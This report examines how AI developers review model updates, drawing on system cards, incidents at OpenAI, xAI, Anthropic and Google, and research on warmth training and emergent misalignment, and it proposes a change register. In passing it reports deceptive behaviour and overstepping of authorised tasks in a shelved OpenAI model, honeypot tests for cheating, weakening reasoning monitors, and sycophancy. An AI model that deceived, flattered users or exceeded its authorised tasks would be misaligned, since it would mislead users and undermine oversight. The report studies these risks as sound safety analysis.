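Mahajan and a co-author (2026) objected in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" means state of the art). They thought Pro was probably the best system in the world for several kinds of work that matter for catastrophic risk, including biological research and computer use, but they could find no public safety results for it. They had noticed the gap by accident while testing another model, when they spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of the cheaper GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Pro did noticeably better. When they looked for OpenAI's own figures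 to check the result, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no card either.

Readers soon pointed out that the Pro models were probably not separate models, and that the practice went back at least to o3-pro in 2025. The post was then corrected. According to one commenter, a Pro version has the same weights as the ordinary one but works through a question several times in parallel and picks the best result. OpenAI had explained its approach in the GPT-5 card, where it called the ordinary version's results "strong proxies" for Pro's.

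The case for relying on proxies is that the weights are the same, and that an outsider can imitate Pro by asking the ordinary model many times and choosing the best answer. If the ordinary model is safe even in the hands of someone who does this, Pro adds little danger. But a safety test usually measures the ordinary model at its ordinary setting. Suppose that it solves a dangerous problem in a fraction $p$ of attempts. The chance that at least one of $n$ independent attempts succeeds is

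$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a $p = 0.2$ chance of success, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts succeeds is about 0.83. Real gains are smaller because attempts at the same problem tend to fail in the same way and the system may not recognise its best answer. Even so, eight attempts can make a model fairly reliable when it looks unreliable on a single attempt.

Testing the Pro version separately matters more when the ordinary model is close to a limit that would change OpenAI's safeguards. GPT-5 Thinking was near the company's "High" threshold for biological risk, so OpenAI ran the biological tests separately on the Pro version. According to the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI again treated the ordinary model's results as strong proxies for Pro's, but tested Pro separately where it judged that the extra computing could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed.

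That rule is sensible, but OpenAI did not say publicly how it had applied it to GPT-5.4. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had made the same complaint about o3-pro. If the company had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, he wrote, it "should just say that". He also noted that the term "system card" is meant to convey that the model is not the only thing that matters. Mowshowitz wanted to see o3-pro's results on the charts, since they would presumably be different.

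Mahajan and a co-author established that OpenAI had published no safety results for GPT-5.4 Pro. They would have bet "significant money" that OpenAI did not test Pro as thoroughly as GPT-5.4 Thinking before release, but they acknowledged having no evidence of what happened inside the company, so their title claims more than they could show. They also thought it highly unlikely that Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous content still applied to it.

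The comparison models were Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both were point releases with cards that included benchmark scores. Here, Anthropic and Google had published more about their strongest systems than OpenAI had about its own.

### The GPT-5.6 updates of August 2026

OpenAI published a much fuller review with the next change to ChatGPT's default model. It had launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 as a family of three models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship, Terra as a cheaper option, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. Four weeks after the launch, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with new versions of Sol and Luna. The July versions stayed in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The name GPT-5.6 Sol now referred to two different models, which OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), a card published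 on the day of the change, distinguishes by month.

OpenAI repeated its tests of severe risk for this update, although it had just tested the July models. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on such risks, a model reaches the High threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. OpenAI uses four tests of laboratory knowledge to help judge this. One has 350 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and the model earns credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Both August models exceeded OpenAI's warning level on three of the four tests, so OpenAI kept them in the High category with the same safeguards as the July models.

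The card also covers several updates in a row, which is rare. OpenAI included scores on the same tests for the original GPT-5.5 Instant and its May and June updates. Higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |
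| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm, single answer | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Self-harm, long simulated conversation | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 |

Several scores changed more between the May and June updates, which kept the model's name, than they did on the switch to GPT-5.6. The May update was presumably the readability update of 28 May. On these tests it cut the rate of unacceptable answers about gore by almost half. Nobody could have predicted this improvement from the release note, and an update described in the same terms could just as easily have made the model worse. Some of the changes may be due to chance, since OpenAI warned that its scores vary between runs.

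The last row is the most troubling. For this test, OpenAI had a simulated user hold a long, deliberately difficult conversation with the model and graded every reply. The rate of unacceptable replies rose from 3.3% for GPT-5.5 Instant's June update to 9.9% for the new Sol, and OpenAI confirmed that the increase was statistically significant. Sol also did significantly worse than the June version on gore and disallowed sexual content in the single-answer tests. For sexual content, OpenAI relied on an extra filter outside the model.

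OpenAI released Sol anyway. It explained that it had seen no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance in trials with real users. It promised to keep monitoring after launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

As in April 2025, good results from real users outweighed a warning from elsewhere in the review. But this time OpenAI had looked for harmful answers as well as what people liked, which makes the online evidence much more relevant. That evidence may still be weak, because conversations about self-harm are a small part of ordinary use and the worst of them are rarer still. A trial would need to be very large to detect a threefold rise in something so uncommon, and OpenAI did not give the trial's size alongside the claim. Some people in distress may also have talked to the new version during the trial, before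 OpenAI had resolved the disagreement.

The card gives outsiders enough information to question the decision, which they lacked in April 2025. It also shows that a new version can have a published review and still do worse than the old one on some safety tests.

### The autumn 2026 addenda

OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers much that the August card does not, including a new set of alignment tests, which check whether the model stays within the limits people set for it and is honest about what it does. OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted how often each model's behaviour raised a serious flag. It asked an outside firm, Gray Swan, to test how well Astra resisted malicious instructions hidden in other people's content. It also studied whether its monitors could still detect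 misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and found that this had become harder.

Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, so some of this extra work was due to the model's abilities and not only to its flagship status. A small update to a model's tone would not need all of this work.

Sol and Luna joined the GPT-6 family on 22 September. Pogorelec (2026) described their attractions as lower costs and better performance in *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices*. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (2026) that it had trained them with methods similar to Astra's. It documented them in an appendix to Astra's card instead of writing a new one.

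Fifteen days later OpenAI updated both models, this time with a separate document, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). By then, alignment tests had become part of the review of an ordinary update. OpenAI tested whether the new versions obeyed restrictions, respected warnings and avoided deceiving users, and also ran the more familiar tests of harmful content, jailbreaks and health advice. For GPT-6.1 Terra, covered in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company added a honeypot test that gives the model a tempting chance to cheat while it works on a hard computer security problem.

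A specialised model can need a different set of tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model aimed at the life sciences, includes a long series of biological tests, one of them on how coronaviruses enter cells. Choosing tests to fit the change makes more sense than repeating one standard set for every update, provided someone has correctly guessed what the change might affect.

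Safety reviews of updates now make up much of what OpenAI publishes on safety. In a recent list of eight documents on its deployment safety site, at least four concerned a new version or variant of an existing GPT-6 model. The version number doesn't determine whether an update gets an addendum or a full card, since GPT-6.1 Terra got an addendum and GPT-6.2 got its own card. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) takes the form of a flagship review, with a complete assessment of severe risks and a section on how OpenAI used the models internally before release. It was published only eleven weeks after Astra's.

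Appendices and addenda save OpenAI work, but readers have to combine them with a base document that may itself have changed. By the end of September, the log at the top of the Astra card had six entries. In one, 19 days after release, OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores because it had set up the original tests wrongly. The log is good practice, but it also shows that the version of a card published at release may not contain the final results.

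OpenAI added the last of the six entries for "dots", a set of always-on agents powered by Astra. It wrote a new safety appendix for the product even though it had already reviewed the underlying model. It had not written one for GPT-5.4 Pro.

### A point release that OpenAI stopped

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Hale (2026) described the concern as security in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported more specifically that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

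This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's review of a point release can block it. The model was not released, so it had no system card, and anyone who judged the company's reviews only by its system cards would miss the clearest case of a review that worked. Companies may well stop other updates at this stage without the press hearing of it, which would make their reviews look less effective from outside than they are.

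The halt to GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would now treat a routine update like the GPT-4o one. Astra is OpenAI's most capable line, and OpenAI had already introduced alignment tests with the original GPT-6 Astra that could block a model even from internal use, so a new version was bound to get close attention. The August decision to release Sol despite its worse results on self-harm is a closer comparison.

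OpenAI described its general approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the day after it released GPT-6.2. It said it isolates models during research, tests their alignment before and during internal use, and protects against misuse and misbehaviour after public release. It also acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Testing before internal use is particularly useful for updates because it can catch a problem before the company has announced a release date or shown the new version to any customer.

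### Changes in the logs without a matching card

System cards cover only the releases that OpenAI chose to document, so its changelogs are a better starting point for finding the rest. Eight entries from January to November 2026 make a small sample: the three changes to GPT-5.2's thinking time and system prompt in January and February, the updates to GPT-5.5 Instant of 28 May and 24 June, and the chat-latest snapshots of 6 August, 7 October and 24 November.

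Two of the eight updates, the snapshots of 6 August and 7 October, came out on the same day as a safety document. The August card gives scores for the May and June updates, which had been released 70 and 43 days earlier. The other four have no matching document in the table, although the GPT-6.2 card, published a week before the November snapshot, may describe the same model.

Half of these eight changes therefore lack a clear match, but they are a small selection from much longer logs, so the proportion is not an estimate for all of OpenAI's updates. OpenAI may also have tested all eight. Every change with published scores involved a new version of a model, while the three from January and February altered only instructions or settings.

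Changing a system prompt or a thinking-time setting usually requires less testing than retraining a model, and a full card for each change would be excessive. But a new system prompt can reach as many people as a new model, as the emergency rewrite of April 2025 did. A change that reaches that many people needs at least a short public note on what the company tested.

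## Listing the changes that can alter a model's behaviour

A company needs a list of all its changes, including unannounced ones, to work out what share had a safety review. It first has to decide which kinds of change to include.

Incidents since 2025 are a good guide to which changes can alter a model's behaviour. The table gives one for each of eight parts of a system. Two involve xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. Two involve Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers.

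| Part that changed | What happened | How long it lasted | Which check it passed or bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | OpenAI's April 2025 update made GPT-4o sycophantic | Up to five days | Passed safety tests and an A/B test; OpenAI overruled its testers' doubts |
| System prompt | Grok raised "white genocide" in unrelated replies, May 2025 | A few hours | Bypassed xAI's code review |
| Code that feeds instructions to the model | Grok posted antisemitic comments, July 2025 | 16 hours | Unclear |
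| Software that runs the model | Three faults made Claude's answers worse, August–September 2025 | Up to six weeks | Anthropic's usual tests and small trial groups missed them |
| Default settings | Claude Code reasoned less, March 2026 | 34 days | Passed internal evaluations |
| Conversation history | Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning, March 2026 | 15 days | Passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff |
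| Router | ChatGPT sent emotional messages to a different model, September 2025 | Became a lasting feature | OpenAI cited tests of the models that would receive the messages |
| Alias or model name | Google redirected a dated Gemini 2.5 Pro preview, May 2025 | Redirected again after seven weeks | Google updated the model card the same day |

### Edits to instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's system prompt on X. For a few hours, Grok kept bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, regardless of what people asked. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that one of these replies went to a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics. xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" and said it had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

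xAI already had a review process for prompt changes. It admitted that the process "was circumvented in this incident", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and promised new measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It did not say what had happened to whoever made the edit, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted. This was at least the second such case, since xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

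To find changes that skipped review, a developer has to build its list from what is running and then look for the matching reviews. If xAI had compiled its list from the requests in its review queue, it would have missed the May edit.

The July incident is harder to explain. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI added a line to Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the line on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025).

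xAI's own explanation, however, blamed a different change. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July it had updated some code upstream of the chatbot, and the update unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions that affected how Grok interpreted people's posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). With two changes to Grok's instructions only days apart, outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

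If xAI is right about the cause, these instructions reached the model through code, so the safeguards it announced in May, which protected the prompt from unreviewed edits, did not cover them. A company that wants to record every change to its model's instructions should therefore log the complete text that reaches the model, not just edits to the prompt file.

The effect of an instruction is also difficult to predict from its wording. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still just predicting the next word.

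### Faults in the software that runs the model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that affected Claude in August and early September 2025.

On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. Roughly 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users were affected much more than average.

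The second fault came from a misconfiguration on 25 August. It sometimes made the model likely to produce words that should have been very rare in context, so a few people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in their replies, and some code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault appeared after engineers removed an old workaround. They had added it in December 2024, when they found that Claude occasionally dropped the most probable next word. In August 2025 they rewrote the code that picks each word and took the workaround out because they believed they had solved the underlying problem. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug, in which a shortcut for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong ones. The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Removing the workaround changed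 how the model behaved for some users, even though few people would think of it as a change to the model.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures. Engineers also make spot checks and release the change to a small group first. The company acknowledged that its evaluations had not captured the problems users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a test of only the final answer can miss it. The evaluations were also noisy, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late in the month.

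Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. This is a sensible response to the routing fault, which a test on a separate, correctly configured server could not have found. Anthropic's account is about quality and does not mention harmful answers, but a fault that makes a model choose the wrong word could introduce errors into advice about a drug dose as easily as into a line of code.

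### Settings, history and one line of prompt

The next spring, people complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in March and April 2026. None of them altered the models' weights, and programmers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected.

In the first change, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks at medium effort. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back. Most kept the new default but complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic restored the higher setting on 7 April.

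On 26 March, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled conversations that had been idle for more than an hour. When the user returned, the program was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, to save time and money. Because of a bug, it kept clearing that reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working, but increasingly without a record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it repeat itself and choose odd tools.

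This bug got through several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The company later used two of its models to review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

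The last change, on 16 April, was an addition to the system prompt meant to make the models less wordy. It included an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and seen no decline on the evaluations it ran. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and measured the effect on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

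The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised to release any change that might reduce intelligence gradually, with time to watch for problems. This is a firmer commitment on prompt edits than anything OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o incident. But Anthropic presented it as a way to protect quality, and did not say whether the evaluations would include safety tests.

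### Routers and redirected names

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025) that ChatGPT's router would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had chosen.

By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system, and users of GPT-4o had noticed. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledged "strong reactions" and explained that the router worked message by message and that any switch was temporary. He said that "sensitive and emotional topics" triggered a switch. The Decoder pointed out that this was broader than the acute distress described in the original announcement. Users also identified one of the models the router switched to as a variant called gpt-5-chat-safety.

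OpenAI had announced the plan, so this model swap was not fully silent. But people could learn of a particular switch only by asking ChatGPT.

OpenAI had a reasonable safety argument, as it said its tests showed that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate. But those tests cover the models that receive the messages, not the router. The router may fail to detect that a person is in danger, or it may mistake an ordinary sad remark for a crisis and change the tone halfway through a conversation. A review of the router should measure both kinds of error, even if every model behind it has passed its own tests.

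Google's redirect of a Gemini preview caused a different kind of complaint. On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and pointed the old name, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, at the new version. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Kilpatrick (2025) presented this as a convenience, writing that "no action is required to use the improved model". Kilpatrick also promised better coding and fewer errors when the model calls other software.

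Many developers did not want the improvement. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one reported that requests that had taken 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. Another posted API response data showing that a request for the March version had gone to the May one. The developer who started the thread accepted that previews can change, but argued that a date in a model's name implies a fixed snapshot. Others answered that a preview is experimental and nobody should have relied on it. One post was titled *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*. These individual complaints show that an update can improve a model for programmers and break it for people using it for other purposes, though they do not establish that the new version was worse overall.

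The redirect also confused people comparing models. Participants in the thread pointed to a long-document test on which the March and May previews now had nearly identical scores, apparently because both names led to the same model. Tests by users in *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* suggested that the March name still led to the March model on Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for businesses. If so, the same name referred to two different models at the same time, depending on which Google service received the request.

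Google has continued to redirect model names. On 26 February 2026, Google announced in its changelog that it would shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 9 March, and on that day the old name began to point to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Google gave 11 days' notice, although it promises at least two weeks in its rules for previews. The same rules define a stable name as one that points to a specific model and usually doesn't change, with gemini-3.5-flash as the example. On 8 October 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.5-flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

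### Presets, memory, tools and filters

Some parts of a system deserve a place on the list even though they have caused fewer well-documented incidents.

A personality preset lets the user choose a manner, such as a warmer or more direct one. If the developer implements it as a standing instruction, a change to its wording is a prompt edit for everyone who has chosen that preset. Other users won't notice the change, and a tester who checks only the default will miss it. Age settings raise the same problem. In September 2025 OpenAI announced special behaviour rules for teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's, and said they would be on by default. Parents would also be able to turn off memory. Testers need to check such rules on an account set up for a teenager.

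Memory is hard to test because it gives each user a slightly different system. A model that has stored months of a user's worries may answer differently than it would in a fresh conversation, where most tests take place.

Tools determine what a model can do and what information it receives. In September 2026, Google replaced the May version of its Antigravity agent, which writes and runs code by itself, and changed the agent's built-in tools. The new version edits a file by replacing selected lines instead of rewriting the whole file, and it can search through files directly instead of running general commands to do so. Google listed these differences in its changelog because some customers had to adapt their programs. A safety reviewer would want the same list, since a new tool may give an agent a new way to do damage.

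A tool can change a model's behaviour even when the developer has changed nothing. After the July incident, people who asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname sometimes got "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), Grok had no surname, so it searched the internet and found a viral meme about the earlier incident. When people asked what it thought about a topic, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI adjusted the prompts. A list of the company's own changes could not have included the meme, so some tests have to run on a schedule as well as after changes.

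The last kind of change is to safety filters. In September 2024 Google released a "civic integrity" filter for the Gemini API, on the same day as two new model versions. Developers usually add filters to make a system safer, but a stricter filter can block legitimate questions and a looser one can let harmful answers through. Both count as changes in behaviour, even though the model's own output stays the same.

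### Whether a small change has a small effect

Two lines of research suggest that small changes to a model can have large effects, which would make it risky for a company to leave minor changes off its list.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether training a model to be friendlier makes it less reliable. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer while keeping its meaning and factual content. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models on the rewritten replies: four open models of various sizes (Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and Llama-70B) and a 2024 version of GPT-4o.

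The researchers compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions with clear right answers, covering general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the error rate on all four sets, by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. These figures come from the version that Nature published in April 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

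The researchers also added a personal remark to each question, or a mistaken belief such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The gap between the warm and original models depended on what they added.

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
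| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The warm models did particularly badly when users were sad. In the paper's example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat, and the warm model agrees that it is. The abstract reports an increase in errors of 10 to 30 points, but the average increase for plain questions was 7.4 points, which is the better figure for ordinary use.

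The most important result for anyone designing a review is that the warm models performed much like the originals on standard tests. Their scores in mathematics and broad knowledge were about the same, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on knowledge, and they refused harmful requests at similar rates. Most of them would probably have passed a review made up of capability and refusal tests.

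Warm replies were shorter, but the increase in errors was still 7.0 points after Ibrahim and colleagues adjusted for length. To check whether the training process itself caused the increase, they trained some of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The 2025 version of the study included two cold models, and the Nature version added GPT-4o, with much the same result. The researchers acknowledged that cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth, but the experiment makes it unlikely that retraining alone caused the extra errors.

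Asking three of the models to be warm through a system prompt, without retraining, also increased errors, though the increase was smaller and less consistent than with retraining. When the user stated a wrong belief, the increase reached 14 points for Qwen-32B and 12 for Llama-70B. The result applies to prompt edits and personality presets, which a company might otherwise treat as cosmetic.

Real products may do better or worse than these models. Companies use more elaborate training and could reward warmth and accuracy together. Messages that combine sadness, a factual question and a wrong belief may also be uncommon. But the training conversations were fairly ordinary, and a company building an AI companion might use much more emotional ones.

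Warmth training left the models' refusals intact, but a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues had a more alarming result, called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned several models on conversations in which the assistant's answers contained code with security flaws. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper that builds on this work, reports that the models learned to write insecure code but also began to behave in toxic ways on general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model.

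Betley and colleagues did not find the effect when they trained models on secure code or, more surprisingly, on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. The educational code was flawed too, so flaws alone cannot explain the misbehaviour. A plausible explanation is that models also learn what sort of assistant would give such an answer, and an assistant that gives people dangerous code without warning them is malicious. Ibrahim and colleagues cite related work in which training on bad advice also caused broad misbehaviour, such as recommending illegal acts.

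The experiment differs from ordinary practice because a developer would not knowingly train a product on sabotaged answers. Flawed examples could still get into a large dataset unnoticed, though. If training on code can change how a model talks about other things, an update meant to improve coding also needs tests of conversation.

Neither experiment shows how often ordinary production updates do harm. The researchers chose changes that they suspected might have side effects, and they tested only a handful of models. The incidents at xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have a similar bias, because people hear about the changes that go wrong. Nobody has published the number of comparable changes that went well. Some changes do go well. Cold training did little damage, and OpenAI's May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant improved several safety scores. The evidence justifies putting small changes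 on the list, but it doesn't show how many of them need a full review.

### The change register

The list, here called a change register, can be a simple database with one entry for each change. Anthropic's experience in August 2025 shows why it is worth having. The company knew that complaints were increasing but had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody at first suspected the load-balancing change made that day.

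Six fields are enough to begin with. The example below uses what Anthropic published about the length limit in Claude Code.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The part of the system, and the exact difference | System prompt: added limits on the length of replies |
| Owner | The person who answers for the change | Not public |
| Date | When it reached the first users and when it ended | 16 April to 20 April 2026 |
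| Versions before and after | Identifiers for the model and everything around it | Prompt without and with the limits, for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |
| Users reached | Products, regions and number of people | People using Claude Code with those models; API customers unaffected |
| Review status | Which tests ran, when they finished and the result | Passed several weeks of internal tests; one later evaluation showed a 3% drop |

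The description should be exact enough for someone else to reproduce the change. "Improved tone" is too vague. For a prompt change, the entry should contain the full prompt before and after, and for retraining it should identify the data and the reward signals.

The owner of each change should be a named person, because a team can't explain the reasoning behind a change. OpenAI's explanations of the GPT-4o update did not make clear who approved it. If nobody knows who owns a change, as with a prompt edit that bypassed review, the blank field is a warning sign.

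Dates should include the time of day, because a fault can last less than a day, as Grok's 16-hour fault in July did. They should also cover any A/B test or early release. Exact start and end times let an investigator reconstruct everything that was running at a given moment. This matters because changes can interact. Anthropic found, for example, that the length limit had hurt coding in combination with other prompt changes.

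The version fields should record the model name and the snapshot it leads to on each service. Otherwise a register could list "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25" both before and after Google's redirect and miss the change. The same entry should identify the prompt, router, tools and filters in use.

The share of requests affected by a fault can understate the share of users affected. Suppose a fault affects 0.8% of messages at random. Someone who sends 45 messages then has about a 30% chance of encountering it at least once, because $1-(1-0.008)^{45} \approx 0.30$. If follow-up messages keep going to the same faulty server, fewer people encounter the fault, but each of them encounters it more often. The register should therefore give both the share of requests and the number of people affected. It should also note whether the change reached a group at particular risk, such as teenagers or people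 in distress.

Each entry should record whether the review finished before or after release and, if there was no review, whether the change didn't need one or bypassed it. Anthropic's length limit had passed its tests, so the entry should also name the tests so that readers can see what they left out.

The company will have to add some entries after the changes have taken effect, as with the bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning. When engineers find such a fault, they should list it as a separate change, date it from the day it began to affect users, and mark it as unreviewed.

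## What company policies and laws count as a change needing review

A company that keeps a change register still has to decide which entries need a review. Several company policies and laws already have rules for this, but their criteria differ. Most company policies call for a review when a model becomes much more capable. The EU's Code of Practice also covers changes in how a model tends to behave, and California's law applies when a developer has "substantially modified" a model. These differences matter for updates like the one to GPT-4o in April 2025, which changed the model's behavior toward users much more than its capabilities.

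### Gains in capability

OpenAI adopted version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main policy on severe risks, on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the sycophantic update. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in one of them if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

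Section 3.2 of the framework sets out which releases OpenAI must assess. The general test is whether a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already dealt with in a Safeguards Report, its internal document on protections. OpenAI gives four examples:

- every frontier model it plans to release
- any agent, even one used only inside the company, that substantially extends what AI can do
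- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- incremental updates and distilled models (small models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

A release that meets the test goes through a set of automated evaluations. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as expert red teaming or a laboratory study. It then makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which has the final say.

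An incremental update therefore needs this assessment only if it is more capable than expected. But someone has to test the update to find out, and the framework requires the automated evaluations only for releases already within its scope. OpenAI may well run them on every update, since it wrote that frequent releases call for evaluations that can keep up, but the framework doesn't commit it to doing so.

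A footnote narrows the scope further. If OpenAI fine-tunes, distils or quantises a model that was below the High threshold, the result "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it needs less memory and computing power. The exemption has covered fewer models as they have improved. OpenAI had already placed the July 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 in the High category for biology, so the footnote could not exempt the August versions.

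When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. This is sensible, but it only works if somebody brings the case to the group, and an engineer who regards an update as routine has no reason to do so.

Other developers have similar rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes the timing and frequency of evaluations among the things these policies usually cover. Under Anthropic's policy in 2025, a model needed a full assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had been fully assessed. This meant either a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The second condition is useful for updates because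 many small changes can add up to a large one without any of them being notable. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, which now relies more on risk reports published every three to six months.

Under its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model at its first external release, and assesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

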